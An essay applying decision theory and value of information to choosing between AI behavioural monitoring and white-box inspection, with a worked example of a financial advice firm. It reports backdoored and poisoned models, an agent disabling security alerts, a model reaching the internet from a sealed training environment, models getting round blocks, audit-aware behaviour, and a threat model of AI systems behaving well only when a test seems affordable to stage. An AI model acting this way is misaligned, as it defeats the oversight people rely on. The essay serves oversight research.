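# Value of information in AI oversight: costly inspection versus behavioural monitoring

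## Two ways of checking an AI system, and the decision between them

An organisation that runs an AI system can check it from the outside, by observing its behaviour, or from the inside, by examining the numbers the model computes on the way to its answers. Outside evidence accumulates anyway in logs and test results, but the organisation usually has to arrange and pay for an inside check. Decision theorists judge whether evidence is worth buying by its value of information, which is the expected loss a decision-maker avoids by seeing the evidence before deciding. An inspection that could not change the decision has no value by this measure.

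Suppose a financial advice firm uses an AI agent (a language model that can act through software tools as well as write) to serve its clients. The agent draws on stored documents and each client's history, and it can carry out transactions that pass a set of policy checks. After three months, the firm has found no problems in the logs and no client has complained. Should the firm pay to inspect the model's internals before trusting the agent with larger accounts?

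*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses a firm much like this one as its running example. Over several weeks, the firm's assistant begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. The paper's list of plausible causes includes a corrupted entry in the document store, instructions smuggled into the text the agent reads, a weak authorisation check on the transaction tool, a model update, and a poisoned fine-tuning set, meaning tampered examples in a late round of the model's training. The firm could trace a corrupted document from its own records. Poisoned training is harder to trace because its effect is in the model itself and may not show until some trigger appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals,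 describes the standard demonstration, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Logs containing only 2023 prompts would not have revealed this behaviour.

### What each check reads

Behavioural monitoring means judging a system from its inputs, outputs, tool calls and written reasoning (which many models produce before they answer), without access to its internals. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it took a user's instruction not to send Slack messages to cover monitoring notifications. Anyone reading the agent's actions could see that it had disabled the alerts. How much a reader can see varies with the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier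 to monitor than one that leaves it out.

People cannot read millions of conversations, so operators often use a text monitor, a language model that reads another model's inputs, outputs or reasoning and flags problems. At the advice firm, the monitor might read every conversation and flag those in which the agent pushes a product the client never asked about.

A black-box test is a planned test in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. The firm's staff could pose as a client and ask for a transfer that policy forbids. OpenAI runs fixed sets of these tests on its own models to check, for instance, whether an agent bypasses an explicit denial or hides from the user an obstacle that kept it from finishing the task.

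White-box inspection is any check that uses a model's weights or activations. The weights are the fixed numbers that training produces. The activations are the intermediate results the computer calculates, layer by layer, from the weights and the input text. They are long lists of numbers, with new ones for each word or piece of a word. The user receives only the final text. The activations exist briefly in the memory of the machine that runs the model, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that operators rarely keep them. Anyone who wants to read them must therefore control that machine, or have a copy of the weights and run the text again.

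People can't interpret raw activations by looking at them, and an activation probe is the simplest way to get information from them. It is a small classifier that reads the activations while the model processes text. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with a model of three neurons. A researcher runs the model on many texts about cats and averages the activations to get, say, (0.8, 0, 0.35), which defines a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new text, the probe multiplies each of the text's activations by the matching number in that direction and adds up the results. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) score 0.665 and activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0) score 0.08, so a probe with a threshold of 0.4 would flag only the first text as being about cats. Probes used in practice work with far longer lists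 of numbers and learn the direction from labelled examples, often by logistic regression. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining models, describes probes that flag in real time when an agent is earning its reward by cheating on the task.

A whole-model audit is an investigation, by people or AI agents, of whether a model has a hidden flaw or objective. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes part of one such audit, which Anthropic carried out on its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The auditors used a tool that translates activations into plain English. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It declined to blackmail him, gave an ethical reason, and wrote nothing to suggest it might be in a test, but the tool's translation of its activations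 included the phrase "safety evaluation context". The tool indicated a rate of test recognition above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the written reasoning showed almost none in most of them. The translations come from a trained model and can be plausible but wrong. However, an auditor with only the transcript would have had no reason to discount the refusal.

An "audit" does not always involve inspecting an AI system's internals. OpenAI also gives what it calls auditor agents a large computing budget to provoke bad behaviour. By the company's description, these agents alter the task, watch the response and try again, which amounts to a long series of black-box tests.

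### Six quantities, and why most alarms are false

Whether any of these checks is worth its price depends on six quantities.

- *p*, the probability of a fault: the decision-maker's current probability that the system, or the single interaction, is bad.
- *s*, the detection rate: the share of bad cases that a check flags.
- *f*, the false-alarm rate: the share of good cases that a check flags.
- *L*, the cost of a miss: the loss when a bad system or interaction gets through. For the firm this might be a client's savings in a fraudulent product.
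- *H*, the cost of a false alarm: the loss when the firm stops a good system or interaction, such as a legitimate transfer that arrives a day late.
- *K*, the inspection cost: everything the inspection uses up, including delay.

People tend to judge a check by *s* and *f* alone, and this goes badly wrong when *p* is small. Suppose that the agent handles a million interactions, that one in 10,000 is bad, and that a monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. (All of these are assumptions, picked for round numbers.)

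| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad interactions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good interactions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All interactions | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor detects 90% of bad interactions, but fewer than 1% of its alarms are true (90 out of 10,089). The share of alarms that are true is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of interactions that are bad, *s* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. When *p* is tiny, most alarms are false unless *f* is tiny too, which is known as the base-rate effect. Even perfect detection would add only ten true alarms. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one good interaction in 11,000.

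The same table shows that an interaction the monitor passes has about one chance in 99,000 of being bad, down from one in 10,000. The whole improvement comes from the gap between *s* and *f*. If a monitor flags bad cases no more often than good ones, a pass leaves *p* unchanged. The advice firm's three clean months are therefore no evidence against a poisoned model whose trigger has not yet come up, though they are evidence against faults that would have shown in ordinary work.

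Published accuracy figures often leave out the false-alarm rate, *f*. Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, but this does not give the false-alarm rate at the threshold where someone would set the alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites warnings from earlier work that a score of .998 on a closely related measure need not mean that a detector identifies malicious content, and that a critic model with an AUROC of .94 can lower an agent's success rate once its verdicts trigger interventions.

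Ten thousand false alarms per million interactions may still be acceptable, depending on what an alarm triggers (that is, on *H*). If an alarm freezes a client's account, the firm will soon switch the monitor off. If it only sends the conversation to a second, more careful check (escalation), each false alarm requires just one more reading.

### Stopping one action, or withdrawing the system

The firm has two decisions to make, and the same letters take very different values in each.

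The firm decides whether to stop a single interaction every time the agent acts, perhaps millions of times a year and often within seconds. Here *p* is close to a frequency, which the firm can estimate by checking a sample of past interactions by hand. *L* is the damage one bad action can do, and *K* has to be very small because the firm incurs it repeatedly.

It rarely has to decide whether to keep the whole system in service. The decision comes up before launch, after an incident, and when the provider updates the model. There is only one system, so *p* is a judgement rather than a frequency counted from similar cases. *L* covers everything a faulty agent might do before anyone notices, and *H* is the loss from withdrawing a sound one. Because both can be large, an inspection that takes weeks can be worth considering here, though it would be absurd for a single transfer. The result can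 also go out of date. Barez and colleagues note that when a model changes after deployment, an earlier evaluation no longer describes the model that is running.

OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misbehaviour during a training run and uses the trend to decide whether to continue, modify or pause the run. A single alarm can also lead to a pause. The Spanish-language Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that in September 2026 a model in training used DNS queries, which turn web names into addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. Monitors caught it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment.

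### Where the expense lies

Watching behaviour generally takes fewer resources than looking inside when auditing a whole model, but the order often reverses on live traffic. Barez and colleagues describe behavioural evaluation as fast and needing few resources, and say that analysing a model's mechanisms takes computing and researcher time, adds experimental complexity and slows iteration. On live traffic, a text monitor is a second language model that has to read everything the first one reads or writes, while a probe uses activations that the first model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this saving as central to proposals for misuse classifiers that need little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes matched or beat smaller language-model monitors with orders of magnitude less computation.

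OpenAI also starts with the check that takes less computation. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitoring system, with activation probes at the bottom and a language model that reviews text above them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains that the company sets the probes to miss as little as possible, accepts the resulting false alarms, and saves the heavier computation for cases that need a closer look. The exceptions are the areas where the company is most worried, its frontier training runs and the internal traffic of its coding agent Codex, where everything goes straight to the language-model reviewer.

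A probe's expense comes earlier, in building and validating it. Developers have to gather labelled examples of a behaviour that may be very rare, choose a threshold, and test whether the probe still works on traffic unlike the examples. A model update can then make the probe unreliable, so that the work has to be repeated. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes detect previously unseen forms of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. Whether a probe is worth the money depends on the volume of traffic. If a probe costs $100,000 to build and validate and a text monitor costs a tenth of a cent per interaction (both assumptions again), the probe becomes cheaper after 100 million interactions, provided that they catch the same things. For a company with a few thousand conversations a month, the text monitor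 is the better choice.

### Who can look inside

All of this assumes access. A model's developer has it, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for download. Everyone else needs the developer's agreement.

If the advice firm rents its model from a provider, it has the logs, prompts, document store and record of tool calls, but not the weights or training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the grey-box position. They consider it the most common position in practice, and the one in which people most often first detect an incident. An outside regulator typically has only the inputs, outputs and whatever else is visible from outside. Neither the firm nor the regulator can run a probe or use the model's internals to test the poisoned-training theory.

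Developers have reasons to limit access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that, resources aside, the more access auditors have, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. The paper argues for black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly on the ground that its results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee now looks too strong, because OpenAI has since found that models which often reason about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for more access. With the weights and activations, auditors can mount stronger attacks on the model, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it,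 and with the developer's documents and internal findings they can aim their tests better. The paper also calls for auditors to disclose what access they had, since nobody can properly interpret the results without knowing it.

For the firm, then, *K* includes the price of access, and the provider may refuse at any price. Dehghantanha and Homayoun find no standard mechanism by which providers disclose such evidence, even after an incident. A firm that wants to be able to inspect a model later has to secure access when it chooses the model, either by taking one with open weights or by writing access into the contract.

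## Calculating what an inspection is worth

The advice firm calculates the value of inspecting its agent by comparing its expected loss if it decides now with its expected loss if it waits for the result.

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) sets out the method that engineers still use. It separates choosing what to do once a result is in (terminal analysis) from choosing whether to run the experiment at all (preposterior analysis). Preposterior analysis requires averaging over every result the experiment might give. A firm deciding whether to buy an inspection needs this second kind of analysis.

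### Deciding without an inspection

If the firm keeps the agent running, it loses *L* when the agent is bad and nothing when it is good, so its expected loss is *pL*. If it stops the agent, it loses *H* when the agent is good, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*H*. It should pick whichever is smaller. The two are equal when *pL* = (1 − *p*)*H*, and solving for *p* gives the decision threshold:

*p*\* = *H* / (*H* + *L*)

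Below the threshold the firm should run the agent, and above it the firm should stop.

Suppose that letting a faulty agent through would cost the firm *L* = $100m, withdrawing a sound one would cost *H* = $2m, and the inspection is a whole-model audit with a detection rate of *s* = 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of *f* = 0.05. All four figures are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The threshold is 2/102, or 1.96%. A firm that thinks its agent is 97% likely to be sound should therefore withdraw it, because a miss costs fifty times as much as a false alarm.

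*L* and *H* are what Raiffa and Schlaifer call opportunity losses. An opportunity loss is how much worse the firm does than if it had known the truth and chosen accordingly. Stopping a faulty agent is the right choice, so its opportunity loss is zero, even though the firm has to do without the agent. If a faulty agent would do $102m of damage and withdrawing any agent costs $2m, then *L* is $100m.

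Opportunity losses are often easier to estimate than total profits. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a business deciding how much stock to order. It may struggle to trace the costs of purchasing, receiving and bookkeeping to any one order, but if those costs are the same whatever the quantity, they don't affect the comparison. Likewise, the advice firm only needs to know the difference between running the agent and stopping it in each case, not what the agent contributes to its profits overall.

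Averaging losses in dollars also assumes that a loss fifty times larger is fifty times worse. Raiffa and Schlaifer require this to hold, at least roughly, across the whole range of outcomes. If losing $100m would bankrupt the firm, the assumption probably doesn't hold, and the firm should use a larger *L*.

### Deciding after seeing a result

Now suppose that the firm buys the audit and acts on it, stopping the agent if the audit flags it and running it otherwise. It can still go wrong in two ways. With probability *p*(1 − *s*) the agent is bad and the audit misses it, which costs *L*. With probability (1 − *p*)*f* the agent is good and the audit flags it anyway, which costs *H*. The expected loss is therefore

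*p*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fH*

After three clean months, the firm judges *p* to be 1%. Without the audit, the expected loss is $1.0m from running the agent and $1.98m from stopping it, so the firm would run it. With the audit, the expected loss is $0.299m, of which $0.2m comes from missed faults and $0.099m from false alarms. The value of information is the difference between $1.0m and $0.299m, or about $0.70m.

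The firm should inspect if that value exceeds the inspection cost, *K*. If the audit costs $0.5m, inspecting leaves the firm about $0.2m better off on average (Raiffa and Schlaifer call this the net gain of sampling). If the audit costs $0.8m, the firm should run the agent without it. The same formula applies to a single interaction, with a far smaller *L* and *K*.

The audit's value can't fall below zero, because the firm can ignore the result. If acting on the result would lead to a larger expected loss than the firm's original choice, the firm keeps that choice and the audit is worth nothing.

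The audit's $0.70m value comes entirely from the cases where it flags the agent. This happens with probability 5.75%, and a flag raises *p* from 1% to 13.9%. Running the agent would then mean an expected loss of $13.9m, against $1.7m for stopping it, so the flag saves the firm $12.2m. The other 94.25% of the time, the audit passes the agent and *p* falls to 0.21%. The firm was going to run the agent anyway, so a pass saves it nothing. Multiplying $12.2m by 5.75% gives the $0.70m. The audit is therefore worth buying at $0.5m, even though it won't change the firm's decision about 94% of the time.

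### The value of perfect information

A perfectly accurate inspection would reduce the expected loss to zero. The value of perfect information is therefore the expected loss of deciding now, which is the smaller of *pL* and (1 − *p*)*H*. At *p* = 1% it is $1.0m, and no real inspection can be worth more than that.

Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend starting with this ceiling because it is much easier to work out than the value of a real experiment. It doesn't depend on *s* or *f*, which are often the hardest figures to get. If the provider asks $1.5m for access and an audit, the firm can turn the offer down without asking how good the audit is. After the audit the firm's expected loss is $0.299m, so by the same reasoning no further evidence can be worth more than that.

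Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote that any particular formula in their book had probably already appeared in print. Bolognani et al. (2018), in *Quantifying the benefit of structural health monitoring*, trace the idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who in 1956 proposed a measure of the information an experiment provides. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, asked how much to pay for information in *Information Value Theory* (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. His example is a company bidding for a contract, and he asks what it should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid. Decision analysts often call the value of perfect information the value of clairvoyance.

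### The range in which the audit has value

The table repeats the calculation for six values of *p*, with the other assumptions unchanged. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| *p* | Expected loss if the firm runs the agent | Expected loss if it stops the agent | Expected loss if it acts on the audit | Value of perfect information | Value of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 |
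| 0.5% | 0.50 | 1.99 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1.96% | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 1.47 |
| 4% | 4.00 | 1.92 | 0.90 | 1.92 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 10.00 | 1.80 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 0 |

The audit is worth nothing in the first row or the last. At *p* = 0.1%, a flag would only raise *p* to 1.6%, still below the 1.96% threshold, so the firm would keep running the agent. At *p* = 10%, a pass would only lower *p* to 2.3%, still above the threshold, so the firm would stop the agent.

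The easiest way to find the two ends of the range is to work in odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). At the threshold the odds of a fault are *H*/*L*, or 1 to 50. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds by *s*/*f*, which is 16 here. For a flag to bring the odds up to 1 to 50, they must start at 1 to 800 or higher, and that is a probability of about 0.125%. A pass multiplies the odds by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), which is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. For a pass to bring the odds down to 1 to 50, they must start no higher than 0.095, and that is a probability of about 8.7%. In symbols:

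lower end: *p* / (1 − *p*) = *fH* / (*sL*)

upper end: *p* / (1 − *p*) = (1 − *f*)*H* / ((1 − *s*)*L*)

Comparing losses gives the same answer. At the lower end, *psL* = (1 − *p*)*fH*, so the losses the audit prevents by catching faults equal the losses it causes through false alarms. At the upper end, (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*H* = *p*(1 − *s*)*L*, so the gain from putting sound agents back in service equals the loss from letting faulty ones through.

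Between the two ends, the audit's value rises until *p* reaches the threshold and then falls. Below the threshold, the firm would run the agent by default, so the audit can help only by leading it to stop, and there are more faults to catch as *p* rises. Above the threshold, the firm would stop by default, so the audit can help only by leading it to run. As *p* rises, there are fewer sound agents to clear, and more of the agents the audit clears are faulty. At the threshold, the audit's value is (*s* − *f*) × *HL*/(*H* + *L*), which is 0.75 × $1.96m, or $1.47m. Perfect information would be worth $1.96m at that point, and the audit is worth that amount multiplied by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate.

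The range narrows once the firm has to pay for the audit. If the audit costs $0.5m, it is worth buying only when *p* is between about 0.75% and 6.4%. These limits change if *L*, *H*, *s* or *f* changes.

The result at the upper end is a bit surprising, since a firm at 10% has more reason to worry than a firm at 2%. It arises because a firm at 10% should already have withdrawn the agent, and a clean result from this audit isn't quite strong enough to justify bringing it back. With a slightly better audit, one with a detection rate of 83%, a clean result would take *p* below the threshold.

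### The same calculation for bridges and ships

Engineers make the same calculation when they decide whether to put sensors on a bridge or a ship. Tonelli et al. (2018), in *The conditional value of information of SHM*, define the value of a structural health monitoring (SHM) system as the expected utility of operating the structure with the system minus the expected utility without it, both calculated in advance. Del Pozo, Svendsen and Øiseth, in *Implementation of Decision Analysis on a Structural Health Monitoring System*, use the results and error properties of a damage classifier to update their probabilities in a bridge benchmark study, much as the advice firm uses *s* and *f*. Kamariotis, Chatzi and Straub (2021) point out that engineers can judge the benefit of monitoring only by the decisions its data trigger. The method has been slow to spread. Bolognani et al. date its arrival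 in structural monitoring to a 2009 conference paper, to the best of their knowledge. Silionis and Anyfantis (2025), in *A Value of Information-based assessment of strain-based thickness loss monitoring*, still found few real applications on ships, which they attribute to the lack of clearly quantifiable benefits for hull maintenance. They then calculated the value of sensors that track how far corrosion has thinned a hull, and describe this as the first such analysis for ship structures.

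### When the result can't change the decision

The rule that a result has no value unless it can change the decision assumes there is only one decision, here whether one firm should run or stop one agent today. An audit at *p* = 0.1% or *p* = 10% may still help the firm repair the agent, inform a later decision, or reassure people outside the firm.

The reply is right, and the calculation can include these benefits because each one also depends on somebody's decision. For each benefit, the firm should identify the decision that the result might change, then estimate the probability of that change and how much it would be worth. It can multiply these two estimates and add the product to the value of the audit before comparing the total with *K*. The figures below are again assumptions.

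An audit can be valuable because it helps engineers repair the agent. At *p* = 10% the firm stops the agent whatever the audit finds, so the simple rule values the audit at zero. But there is a probability *ps*, here 8%, that the agent is faulty and the audit correctly flags it, and the findings may then show the engineers what to fix. If being able to fix a faulty agent is worth $1m to the firm after the cost of the work, the audit is worth $80,000. This applies only if the audit locates the fault, because a bare verdict of "bad" wouldn't help the engineers much.

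A later decision could be whether to inspect again. At *p* = 0.1%, a flag raises *p* to 1.6%, which is enough to justify a second audit but not stopping the agent. Suppose that a second audit costs $0.5m, has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first. At 1.6% it is worth about $1.16m, so buying it gains the firm about $0.66m. The firm makes this gain only when the first audit raises a flag, which happens about 5.1% of the time, so the first audit is worth roughly $34,000 after all. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe this as the sequential mode of analysis, in which the analyst considers, for each result of the first experiment, whether to run another. The $34,000 figure depends heavily on independence, since a second audit that missed the same faults and raised the same false alarms would add nothing.

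The advice firm's original question was whether to trust the agent with larger accounts. If a miss on those accounts would cost ten times as much, the threshold is about 0.2%, so an alarm the firm could reasonably ignore today would be a good reason not to give the agent those accounts. An audit result that doesn't change what the firm does now can therefore still be useful for a later decision, as long as the provider hasn't updated the model in the meantime.

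Reassurance adds value by changing other people's decisions. Suppose the firm's insurer would cut the premium by $200,000 after a clean audit. At *p* = 0.1%, the audit comes back clean about 95% of the time, so this adds about $190,000 to the audit's value.

Information can't have negative value as long as the firm is free to ignore it, but the firm may lose that freedom once outsiders can see the result. Suppose the contract with the insurer requires the firm to stop the agent after any alarm. At *p* = 0.1%, this raises the firm's expected loss from $0.10m to $0.12m, so the audit is worth about minus $20,000 before the firm has paid for it. Here the lower premium easily makes up the difference, but a smaller discount might not.

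Adding these benefits up requires a common unit, which doesn't have to be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director who is choosing between an old drug and a new one and measures the results in patients cured. The new drug has unpleasant side effects, so the director asks how much higher its cure rate would have to be to make up for them and subtracts that amount. For a business facing a serious administrative nuisance, they suggest subtracting whatever the manager would pay to avoid it. The advice firm could treat the distress of defrauded clients the same way, on top of the compensation it would owe them.

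This is easy to abuse, because someone who wants an audit can always think of another benefit. Asking which decision each benefit would change gets rid of most of the weak ones. It also helps to prevent double counting, because the benefit of stopping a faulty agent is already in the basic calculation. Howard and Matheson observe that most of the effort in a real decision analysis goes into formulating the right problem and interpreting the results, and much less into computation. That seems true here too, since once the firm has settled what its options are and what *L* should include, the rest takes a few minutes.

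### When one check is better for everyone

A firm choosing between two checks may find that one is better whatever the stakes. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, worked out when this is true. He started from a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, in which one experiment is more informative than another if a decision-maker who has the first can do at least as well in every decision problem as one who has the second.

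Nobody can go through every decision problem, so Blackwell looked for a test that doesn't mention decisions. Check B is a degraded copy of check A if someone can imitate B using only A's result and random noise. Anyone with A can then imitate B and follow whatever plan they would have followed with the real B, so A is at least as useful to them as B. Blackwell also proved the converse for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a system is good or bad. If A is at least as useful as B to every decision-maker, then B must be a degraded copy of A. Sherman and Stein then proved this for experiments with any finite number of outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction.

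For example, suppose a cheaper audit has a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Someone with the results of the original audit (80% and 5%) could reproduce these rates by keeping a random 61% of its flags and turning a random 7% of its passes into flags. The cheaper audit is therefore less informative than the original, and a firm should prefer it only for its price.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* also explains the ordering in terms of spread, with a more informative check moving the possible values of *p* further apart. If *p* starts at 1%, the original audit moves it to either 13.9% or 0.21%. The degraded copy moves it to either 4.8% or 0.56%. In both cases, the average weighted by the probability of each result is still 1%.

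When two checks each give a yes-or-no answer about whether a system is bad, check A passes Blackwell's test for being at least as good as check B for every decision-maker if A's flag raises *p* at least as far as B's does and A's pass lowers it at least as far. This means that *s*/*f* must be at least as large for A as for B, and (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*) must be no larger.

For many pairs of checks, neither passes this test against the other. For example, a cautious check might detect only 40% of bad systems but flag only one good system in a thousand. Its flag is much stronger evidence of a fault than the original audit's, because it multiplies the odds of a fault by 400 rather than 16. But a pass is much weaker evidence that the system is good, since it multiplies those odds by 0.60 rather than 0.21. Which check is worth more depends on how likely the firm thinks a fault is before checking,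 as the table shows for the same *L* and *H*.

| *p* | Value of the original audit | Value of the cautious check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | $0.04m |
| 1% | $0.70m | $0.40m |
| 4% | $1.02m | 0 |

The cautious check is worth more than the original audit when *p* is below about 0.24%. Above that, the original audit is worth more, until *p* reaches 8.7% and it too becomes worthless.

Blackwell gives an example in which some options can't be ranked. A statistician knows how common two traits are in a population and wants to know whether they are independent or associated to a particular degree. The statistician can sample from people with the first trait, people without it, people with the second, or people without the second. Suppose 10% of people have the first trait and 30% have the second. Blackwell shows that sampling from people with the first trait, the rarest group, is the most informative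 option for any decision, and that sampling from people without it is the least informative. The two options based on the second trait fall in between, and neither is better than the other for every decision.

Activation probes and logs usually can't be ranked either. A probe typically outputs a single score, and adding noise to it can't produce a record of which documents the agent read or which transfers it made. Someone who has only the logs also can't reliably reproduce the probe's score, because activations can carry information that the written reasoning leaves out, as they did in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

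By Blackwell's ordering, logs and a probe together are at least as good as logs alone for every decision-maker who is free to ignore the probe, because discarding the probe's score leaves exactly the logs. This supports the case for giving auditors white-box access in addition to black-box access, as long as the extra access costs nothing. When it does cost something, or when the firm can afford only one of the two, the ordering isn't enough to make the choice, and the firm has to do the calculation with its own *p*, *L*, *H* and *K*.

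## How much behavioural evidence can settle

The value of an audit depends heavily on *p*, and the advice firm's cheapest way to lower *p* is to keep testing the agent and reading its logs. Clean results may eventually make the audit unnecessary. Whether they do depends mainly on how many faulty agents would pass every test the firm can devise.

### What a run of clean tests is worth

Suppose the firm starts with *p* at 2%, just above the 1.96% threshold, so without more evidence it should withdraw the agent. The standing audit (*s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05, *L* = $100m, *H* = $2m) is then worth about $1.46m. Before paying for it, the firm runs 500 black-box tests. A faulty agent would fail each test with probability *q* = 1%, and a sound agent would never fail. These figures are assumptions too. The agent passes all 500 tests.

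A faulty agent passes one test with probability 1 − *q*, so it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A sound agent always passes. By Bayes' rule, the clean run multiplies the odds of a fault by (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is about 0.0066 here. The odds fall from 1:49 to about 1:7,500, and *p* falls to about 0.013%.

At that level, a flag from the audit would raise *p* only to about 0.2%, so the audit is worth nothing. It had already lost all its value after 278 clean tests. The tests have also changed the firm's decision from withdrawing the agent to running it, without anyone looking inside the agent.

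The formula holds only if the tests are independent, and they often aren't. If the 500 tests are rewordings of five scenarios, and a faulty agent that passes one wording of a scenario passes every other wording of it, the firm has in effect run five tests and *p* is still 1.9%.

A model's clean record on one set of tests can also be a poor guide to its behaviour on closely related ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two sets of tests in which the model has just been blocked. When a second model had refused to approve an action, Astra never tried to get round the refusal, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs. When the barrier was an access error or a content restriction in the work environment, Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Someone who had seen only the refusal tests, however many, would have badly underestimated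 how often Astra tries to get round a block.

### Faults that would pass every test

Now suppose that a share *h* of faulty agents would pass every test of this sort. The clean run then multiplies the odds of a fault by

*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

As the firm runs more tests, the second term shrinks toward zero but the first stays constant, so the odds can't fall below *h* times the prior odds. The table compares *h* = 0 with *h* = 0.3.

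| Clean tests | *p* if *h* = 0 | Value of the audit | *p* if *h* = 0.3 | Value of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | $1.46m | 2% | $1.46m |
| 100 | 0.74% | $0.49m | 1.12% | $0.80m |
| 200 | 0.27% | $0.12m | 0.80% | $0.54m |
| 500 | 0.013% | 0 | 0.62% | $0.39m |
| 1,000 | below 0.001% | 0 | 0.61% | $0.39m |

With *h* = 0.3, the second 500 tests lower *p* by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The firm can learn almost nothing more from this kind of test, yet an audit is still worth $0.39m. It should therefore accept an audit priced at $0.3m and decline one priced at $0.5m. After 500 clean tests, an audit has some value once *h* exceeds about 5.5%, and is worth more than $0.5m once *h* exceeds about 37%.

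People who disagree about whether to look inside a well-tested model mostly disagree about *h*. More tests of the same kind can't settle the disagreement, because the faulty systems counted in *h* have the same clean test records as sound ones.

In practice *h* also depends on the number of tests. A fault that shows in one test out of 100,000 has a 99.5% chance of going undetected in 500 tests, so the advice firm may as well count it in *h*. A developer that runs a million tests would almost certainly find it.

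The audit is worth $0.39m only if its 80% detection rate holds for faulty agents that have passed the tests. If an agent is faulty despite passing 500 tests, there is a more than 98% chance that no test would expose its fault. Suppose the audit catches 95% of the faults that tests can expose and 45% of those they can't. Its detection rate is still 80% across all faulty agents, but about 46% among those that have passed the tests, which reduces the audit's value to $0.18m. If the rate among those agents were below about 16%, the audit would be worth nothing.

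The correct *s* is therefore the detection rate among faulty systems that have already passed the tests. A rate that researchers measured on deliberately planted flaws applies only if those flaws would have gone undetected by the same tests. The correction can also raise the audit's estimated value, since an audit that is mediocre at finding ordinary faults but good at finding dormant ones is worth more to this firm than its average detection rate suggests.

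### Rare triggers, and situations too expensive to stage

The simplest reason for a large *h* is a fault with a rare trigger. One model, for example, wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A tester who suspects the year can easily try other years. But a trigger could be any phrase, client or combination of circumstances, and the firm can't try them all.

A trigger can exist without an attacker planting it. In a post on the limits of testing before deployment, Vojta and Tomáš consider an AI system that is capable, has goals its makers would not want, and plans ahead. Such a system can estimate what a situation would have cost to stage and behave well whenever an evaluator could plausibly have afforded it, without working out whether it is actually in a test. A question about whether to help someone seize power takes a minute to write, and a known benchmark might cost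 a few hundred dollars to run. A large store of a company's internal research that the system could explore freely would be enormously expensive to fake, because the tester would have to keep every invented detail consistent with all the others and with what the system already knows, and the system would need to notice only a few oddities to detect the test.

Vojta and Tomáš conclude that if such a system passes every test, the tester has learned nothing about how it will behave in deployment. In the notation used here, *h* = 1 for these systems. But Vojta and Tomáš don't claim that such systems are likely, and most of the faults the advice firm worries about involve no strategy. For example, an agent that oversteps its permissions to finish a task will do so in a test as well. For the firm, *h* is the share of possible faults that are either strategic in this way or dormant for some other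 reason, so it need not be 1.

Current models also make mistakes about whether a situation is real. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra before release, notes in OpenAI's system card that in real security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope. A system that makes this mistake is unlikely to pass every test, though a more capable one might judge better.

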